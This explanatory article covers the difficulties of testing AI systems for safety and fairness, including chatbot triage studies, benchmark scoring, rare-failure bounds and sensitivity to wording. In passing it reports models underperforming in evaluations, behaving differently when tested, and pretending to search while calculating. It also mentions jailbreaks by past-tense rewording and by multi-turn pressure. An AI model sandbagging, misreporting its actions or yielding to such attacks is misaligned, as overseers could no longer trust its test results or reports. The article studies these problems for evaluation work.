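# Why Testing AI Systems for Safety and Fairness Is Hard

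## What a safety or fairness test consists of

A safety test checks whether an AI system's behavior could harm someone, and a fairness test checks whether the system treats some people worse than others. Companies and governments rely partly on these tests when deciding whether to release a model, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written with guidance from over 100 experts.

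"Safety" has no single agreed meaning. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a workshop of researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water. This is a nuisance in a laboratory but something worse in the home of a person who needs assistance. A test therefore has to start from a narrower claim than "this system is safe." It also needs a system to examine, inputs to give it, a grader, a score, and an inference from the score to how the system will behave in real use.

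### The parts of a test of a health chatbot

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers medical questions from the public. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage, or advice on how urgently a person needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

**The claim.** For safety, a developer would want to be able to claim that the chatbot sends people with emergencies to the emergency department. A fairness claim would be that its advice does not change with the patient's race or sex. Both concern propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted, more than capability, which is what it can do when testers try to get its best performance. A model can have a capability and not use it. In one asthma case, the chatbot's explanation correctly described rising carbon dioxide as an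 early sign of failing breathing, but the chatbot still recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

**The system under test.** This is the model together with any instructions, tools, filters and interface that the test includes. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the public website and opened a new conversation for every question. Their test therefore included a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or to limit the harm. In this case, it was a "Help is available" banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in 16 of 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in 0 of 16 when the same message also contained normal laboratory results. Testers who queried the model alone through a programming interface would not have seen the banner. Kasneci and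 Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that safety belongs to the whole deployed system and not to the model. The banner illustrates their point well, although their paper is a perspective piece without new data.

The researchers built the test's inputs from 30 medical scenarios. They wrote two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, which made 60 short case descriptions, or vignettes. They then varied four things: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it contained a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. Each had two settings, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions and 60 × 16 = 960 responses. All four are examples of context, meaning everything besides the request itself that affects the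 output or its consequences. Each prompt also told the chatbot to choose one of four levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now).

The **grader** is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Here the final step was a mechanical comparison of the chatbot's letter with a reference letter. Three physicians among the authors had set the reference letter using clinical guidelines, which required judgement.

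Longer answers need another arrangement. HealthBench, OpenAI's own health benchmark, is a set of 5,000 conversations with marking schemes by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026). (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems.) Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model does the marking. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula for the score of conversation $i$:

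$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, between −10 and 10, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose a scheme gives 10 points for sending the patient to hospital, 5 for explaining the warning signs and −8 for suggesting a wait until morning. An answer that explains the signs and suggests waiting gets (5 − 8) / 15 = −0.2. The overall score is the average over conversations, cut off at 0 and 1. If nine other answers get 0.9 each, the average is (8.1 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.79. A reader who sees only "79%" cannot tell that one of the ten answers was dangerous.

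A test's score depends on which cases it includes. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the reference. The 64 responses came from only four vignettes, each run 16 times, which covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give a rate of 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither mix of cases reflects how often each emergency occurs among real users, so neither percentage measures how often the chatbot under-triages their emergencies.

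In the fairness comparison, under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the data were compatible with anything from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 against them, so the researchers could not rule out unequal treatment.

**The inference to real use.** Ramaswamy and colleagues considered their test lenient, since real patients describe their symptoms less completely than a physician's vignette does. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues questioned how much of the result came from the test itself. They ran the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six other models. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when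 the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the rewritten cases but required a single-letter answer. The graders had placed all the free-text "failures" at level C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but these answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high.

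Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it triages safely. Their design also cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how graders scored it. The asthma case with symptoms alone scored poorly in every format, although the physician who audited the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible advice for it. The original study supports the claim that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health, given that study's prompt, usually rated these asthma cases below the emergency level. It does not show that the product misses half of all emergencies. Results also vary with the system and the cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, reports under-triage in high-risk cases ranging from 4 of 50 responses for ChatGPT-5.5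 to 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. Its cases and prompts differed from those of the January study, so the lower figures are weak evidence of improvement.

A test can also include the people who use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten medical scenarios. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In the same study, 1,298 members of the British public worked through the scenarios, some with one of the models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than those without one. They left out symptoms and did not always accept a model's correct suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better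 at getting information from users, but that would have to be tested with users.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Established software testing methods do not settle whether an AI system is safe or fair, because they depend on a test oracle. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes an oracle as the thing that determines whether a test passed or failed. For a program that computes sales tax, the oracle is easy because the law fixes the right amount for each purchase, and the tester compares the program's output with that amount.

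No such specification exists for good health advice. Many different replies to "I have had a headache for three days" are acceptable, and which ones depends on who is asking. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that there is a range of good answers where the tax program has only one. A tester must decide which answers fall within that range, so that the test accepts legitimate variety but still catches real failures.

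The inputs are also open-ended. A tax program accepts a few fields of known type, while a chatbot accepts anything a person can type. Engineers can normally measure how much of a program their tests have covered, but *Science of Safe AI* reports that adequate measures of coverage are still missing for AI systems. A tester therefore cannot say what share of the possible conversations a test has reached.

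Results also vary between runs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words or word fragments and usually picks among them with some randomness. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that identical prompts can therefore lead to different responses. This undermines regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change and expect the same results. Small differences in wording can also change the response. Bean and colleagues found that two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

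Finally, engineers can check a large program piece by piece, but what a language model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numerical parameters. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, or isolate the parts responsible for a behaviour. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, has worked for some small neural networks, such as ones that keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. *Science of Safe AI* describes serious difficulties in scaling it up. Verification also needs a mathematical statement of the requirement, and nobody has one for requirements such as "does not give dangerous advice".

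*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) argues for keeping older testing methods wherever they remain effective, and much of a chatbot product is still ordinary code that these methods can test. When engineers can't specify the correct outputs, they can still test how outputs should relate to each other, a technique called metamorphic testing. The race and sex comparison in the ChatGPT Health study is an example. If the triage level changes when only the patient's race does, something is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right level. But a system that gives everyone the same bad advice would still pass this test.

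### Anthropic's ranking of 2023

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) drew on the company's work with its own Claude models and ranked six kinds of evaluation from less to more challenging. Multiple-choice tests came first, followed by collections of tests built by outsiders. In the third kind, paid workers chat with two models and pick the better response. The fourth was red teaming by national security specialists. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. Tests written by AI models came fifth, and audits by an outside organisation came last.

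Even the simplest tests are hard to run and interpret. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, replacing "(A)" with "(1)" in the answer options could shift accuracy by about 5%. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, took a full-time engineer a week to set up. Its scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias, and some Claude models scored 0. The team was pleased until one of BBQ's developers asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not. A model that never answers is useless, but it gets the same score as one that answers without bias.

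The problems with the hardest tests had more to do with people and institutions. Specialists with security clearances may be unable to tell the developer what they found. Auditors from the Alignment Research Center withheld details of their method from Anthropic to protect the integrity of the audit. Anthropic later concluded that it could have helped them find more concerning behaviour if it had known those details. That is the view of the company being audited, and an auditor might put more weight on independence. The tests are ranked by difficulty, not value. An audit costs more than a multiple-choice test but can still miss things.

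### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it behaves in use afterward. They attribute it to three limitations.

Many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure, a problem researchers call poor construct validity. In a multiple-choice test, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have performed worse in an evaluation than they do elsewhere. Testers therefore cannot correct for the problem by lowering every score.

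Good test scores do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested three models on 236 exam questions matched to the ten scenarios in their study. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Tests with simulated patients did not reliably predict real users' results either. The simulated patients did better than the real users, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

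Last, nobody can anticipate every failure before release. Researchers have found, for example, that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training. Ramaswamy and colleagues discovered the crisis banner's odd behaviour when the product was already in public use. They found it because their design gave each scenario a second version with medical findings. A test set with only one of the two versions would have shown the banner either always working for that patient or never working.

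The obstacles described below affect different parts of a test. Rare failures limit what a score can show, because a finite set of inputs may not trigger any of them. Changes of setting affect the inputs and the choice of system to test, and differences between users make it hard to grade an answer on its own. Disagreement about what equal treatment requires makes it hard even to define the claim in a fairness test. Attackers look for inputs that the testers did not try. Writing inputs and grading answers require specialists, and disagreement between graders makes the score uncertain. If a model hides what it can do, or behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a less reliable guide to its behaviour in real use.

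## What a clean test record shows about rare failures

In the supplementary test of ChatGPT Health, none of the 128 responses under-triaged the case, which is good evidence against a high failure rate in the four emergencies tested. But a chatbot that fails in 1 of every 100 such cases would still produce 128 responses without a failure 28% of the time. A clean record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and for a product with millions of users, even a low rate can mean many failures.

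### The bound for zero failures

Suppose that a system fails in a share $p$ of conversations, and that testers try it on $n$ conversations chosen at random. It passes each test with probability $1-p$, so it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

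Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is a bound at 95% confidence, which means that if the failure rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and nobody can tell which from the record alone. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. Drug-safety specialists call the 95% formula the rule of three and use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

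After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which at 10 million conversations a day is 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and there could still be ten failures a day.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below some limit. About 300,000 clean tests are enough to show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tests, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026).

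### When the tests are related, or unlike real use

The bound assumes that the grader catches every failure, that the tests are independent, and that they come from the same mix of conversations as real use. Safety tests often break the last two assumptions.

Test writers commonly produce many prompts from a few templates, changing a name or a phrase each time. If a model handles one version safely it will probably handle the others safely too, so the twentieth version adds less information than the first. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, in which $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $r$ is the correlation between results from the same template:

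$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Take 1,000 prompts made from 50 templates of 20, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 prompts are worth about 95 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. The correction is an approximation, but the size of the effect is clear:

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | Bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10 million conversations |
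|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 0.26 | 168 | 1.8% | 180,000 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 310,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 580,000 |

The figure of 0.26 comes from *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, rather than from a safety test. The study collected 2,400 responses by giving 120 prompts to four models five times each. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set gave only as much information as 407 independent responses.

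Testers normally estimate the correlation from their results, but they can't do this when every test passed, because the results don't vary. The clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions are zero in this case, because no score differs from the average. Testers have to use a correlation from a similar test or assume the worst case, in which all responses to the same template count as one test. ChatGPT Health's 128 clean responses would then amount to four tests, one for each emergency, and the bound on the failure rate would be 53%. That is surely too pessimistic, but the earlier results on asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis show how strongly failures can cluster in one condition.

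The measured failure rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a developer's report of 4 failures in 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many failed, so the failure rate per response, which matters most to users, is unknown.

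Unrepresentative tests are a worse problem, because no formula corrects for them. If 1 in 200 real conversations is of a kind missing from the test set, and the system fails in a fifth of those, the real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but even 3 million clean tests that leave out those conversations would not reveal it. The assumption that test inputs resemble real ones fails entirely when an attacker chooses inputs on purpose.

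OpenAI's own data show how far test results can differ from behaviour in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the released models' behaviour with their results on the company's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For extremist content, the tests gave a failure rate of 0.0% for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between the two. Even a representative test of a few thousand prompts would probably miss failures this rare. When the tests did find failures, they could still get the direction of change wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in the tests but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in use.

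### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Since millions of tests are often unaffordable, some researchers try to get more information out of each one. A pass can hide how close the system came to failing. Because answers vary between runs, a prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Their method uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt will be in a much larger deployment. It works as follows:

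1. For each of the $m$ test prompts, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A higher score means a riskier prompt.
3. Rank the prompts and keep the ten highest scores. The $i$-th highest score is one that a share $S$ of about $i/m$ of all prompts would reach.
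4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected after release. The forecast score is $-(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back into a probability.

As a simplified example with two points on the line, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-riskiest fails once in a million tries ($10^{-6}$) and the riskiest fails once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). Going from the top 1 in 100 prompts to the top 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, every further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to about −2.7 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and −1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. Since $10^{-1.8}$ is about 1.7%, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in 60 tries, even though no prompt in the test failed more than once in 10,000.

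The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Many common distributions have tails that look roughly straight on this scale, but some don't, so the method has to be checked against data.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all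 the scores.

Even a factor of ten is a large error, and the average error was about a factor of 50. In most of these experiments, the researchers also tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence because doing so takes little computation. This misses the many other ways a model can word the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

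The largest deployment in the study was small enough that a developer could simply have tested it. The method is meant to extend the line to billions of prompts, and nobody has checked it at that scale. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, and did not study what happens when users start asking for different things.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a case where the method fails consistently. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was about 60 times too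 low.

A forecast can come out too low for at least two reasons. The tail may curve upward, so that risk grows faster than the straight line used to predict it. Or the deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, so the line describes only the common kinds. In one experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecaster can predict the rare prompts' scores from the common prompts' scores if the two are largely unrelated.

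Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model by training it so that its riskiest prompts fall on the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Without a safeguard, the training made the forecast more accurate partly by making the model worse, and the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. A model trained against a risk score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

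*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do the first step, estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, with far fewer samples. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. But the method requires access to the model's internal parameters, and they tried it on fairly small models that do not reason at length before answering.

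Their results also show that a model's response to one prompt is a poor guide to how it will respond to similar ones. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the system. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of failing on one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of failing on the riskiest rewording. It would almost certainly have passed a test that used only the original wording.

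Outside testers who cannot see a model's parameters can instead search for rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the worst responses, generate similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes the threshold at each of four stages, the worst behaviour has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Testers can calculate this without waiting for the behaviour to turn up by chance. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses. However, the probabilities refer to artificial prompts assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

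### Real traffic, staged release and monitoring

Developers can make a test more representative by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last response, and had the new model write a replacement. A grader then counted how many of the new responses were harmful or deceptive. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations this way, covering four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Users never see the replacement responses, so a developer can find a failure before it harms anyone.

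The researchers could compare this simulation with Challenging Prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. In predicting the actual rates for GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did only about as well overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

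The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Better engineering could reduce those differences, but the simulation would still be limited by its sample size. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Old conversations also cannot show what users will do with abilities the old model lacked.

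Staged release lets a small group use the system first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. After $n$ clean conversations, the failure rate is probably below $3/n$, so a next stage that is $k$ times as large should contain at most about $3k$ failures. A developer who expands tenfold at each step accepts up to 30 failures per step, however long the clean record is. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious a failure is, which could range from a rude reply to a death. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more formal version of staged release that Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles, in which conservative estimates from safe operation so far determine how widely to deploy next.

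Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a common failure can harm, but developers find the failure only when it happens to early users. They are likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100,000. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. If a company starts with invited professionals, a clean first stage is weak evidence of how the system will treat teenagers.

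Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests because it examines real use, but it detects failures only after they have reached users. OpenAI describes repeating its pre-release measurements on live traffic to check its forecasts. Williams and colleagues found this way that calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. The measurements also showed that sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, although the simulation had predicted a decrease.

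Even monitoring has a detection limit if it relies on a sample. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten unknown kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out new misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. At 10 million responses a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur about 286 times a day. Checking every response would lower the limit, but a grader with only the conversation still cannot tell whether a patient followed bad advice and came to harm.

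User complaints can reveal such cases, but they are a poor guide to how common a failure is, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem without reporting it. Drug regulators face the same difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

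Jones and colleagues suggest a form of monitoring that could warn developers before the first failure. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability among live prompts and use the trend to estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. The researchers did not test the idea, and a new kind of prompt could still cause a failure that the trend did not predict.

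## How the setting changes what a model does

Anthropic reported in 2023 that trivial formatting changes could move an MMLU score by about 5% without making the questions harder. Examples included relabelling the answer options, swapping parentheses for square brackets, and adding a space before the answer. The company described a related problem with HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers run on models from many developers. Claude was trained with one fixed text format for conversations, but HELM didn't use that format because it had to prompt every model in the same way. As a result, Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers, and Anthropic considered Claude's HELM scores misleading.

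Such effects arise because the probabilities a language model assigns to the next word depend on all the text so far. That text can include earlier messages, attached documents, tool descriptions and standing instructions from the operator (the company that built the product on the model), as well as the user's latest request. It can also include signs that the conversation is a test. Any change in the text changes the probabilities, usually slightly, but sometimes enough to turn a refusal into an answer. The failure rate for a request therefore depends on the setting, and the 3/n bound from a test with no failures holds only for the mix of settings the testers used.

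### Wording, format and scoring

Later measurements found much larger swings than 5%. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups, any of which a careful tester could have defended. Gemma 4 31B scored anywhere from 31% to 89%, depending on the set-up. It came first in all six orderings of the answer options when they were labelled with plain letters, but Qwen3-14B came first in all six when the labels were digits.

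The scoring method mattered even more. A tester can read the answer from the text the model writes, or compare the probabilities the model gives to each option. In the standard set-up, the 12 models averaged 75%. If a question counts only when the model gets it right under every scoring method, the average falls to 31%. If the model must instead get it right under every option order tested, the average is 60%.

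In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity is a fault in the scoring, because rigid programs mark correct answers as wrong if they come in an unexpected form. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's, so automatic scoring works if it is flexible enough.

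This may also explain much of Parupudi's result, because Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program could not read. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict stayed the same across all templates for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so the wording caused the changes. On the other questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. They have little effect on a ranking of models by knowledge, but they matter more in a safety test, because catching one emergency does not make up for missing another.

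Wording also affects whether a model answers at all. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes tests on eight models in which a single alarming word, unrelated to the request, raised the refusal rate by up to 49 percentage points. In a harmless prompt that a model tended to refuse, replacing one ordinary word with a synonym lowered refusals by up to 28 points. These are the largest effects, and most words probably have much smaller ones. Still, a model's refusal rate on a benchmark depends partly on the benchmark's vocabulary, so two benchmarks on the same subject can produce different rates for that reason alone.

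### Language

An international network of government AI safety institutes has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists these three and found no later one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language results. Singapore's institute led the work, and native speakers checked translations of the English prompts into nine other languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are now old.

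Human annotators judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. Averaged across languages, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Overall, the models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but all languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The gap was wider in some categories. When prompts tried to trick the models into ignoring their instructions, the share of acceptable replies in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili fell to around 50% for at least one model.

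English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best language for one model and 14% below for the other. Chance could explain several points of each gap, because each language had only about 150 privacy prompts and English was compared with whichever language did best. The institutes also based the main results on a single run per language.

Translating a test can change what its results mean. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts no longer described anything malicious. In Telugu, one model replied to a question about a private person with incoherent text about a film star. That answer revealed no private information, but it is weak evidence that a safeguard worked.

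The grader can also become less accurate when the language changes. Vij and colleagues found that a language model's verdicts differed from those of human annotators for 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. These error rates are as large as the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure. Without the human verdicts, a reader could not have known whether the gap came from weaker safeguards or from grading errors.

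### Long conversations

Many safety tests send one message and grade one reply. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) used longer conversations, in which a second copy of the model played a user who kept pressing for a harmful answer. It tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. The models' first replies were safe 85 to 100% of the time. This fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the 51st.

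The experiment combines length with pressure, so it does not show what happens when a user talks for a long time without applying pressure. However, Salmani and Lewis found that the model's replies kept getting less safe in the later stages even as the simulated user's messages became milder. This suggests that the accumulated history itself has an effect, although a user can still pursue a harmful aim through mild messages. Because the experiment used only two requests and one automatic grader, the direction of the result is more convincing than the exact percentages.

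In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) kept the length of a conversation fixed and varied how warning signs were spread across it. They wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg, and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five come in the last message. In the other, the user mentions one in every fifth message. Community mental health support workers set the minimum response they would expect, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. They almost never expected less when the signs were spread out than when they came all at once.

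| Model | Suggested support, signs in one message | Suggested support, signs spread out | Met the workers' standard, one message | Met the workers' standard, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |

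All six models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out, and four of them almost never met the standard. The score covers only the reply at turn 21, so any help a model suggested earlier does not count. The automatic grader was a Claude model, and the two Claude models did best. However, one of the researchers graded 80 replies without knowing which version they came from, and agreed closely with the automatic grader.

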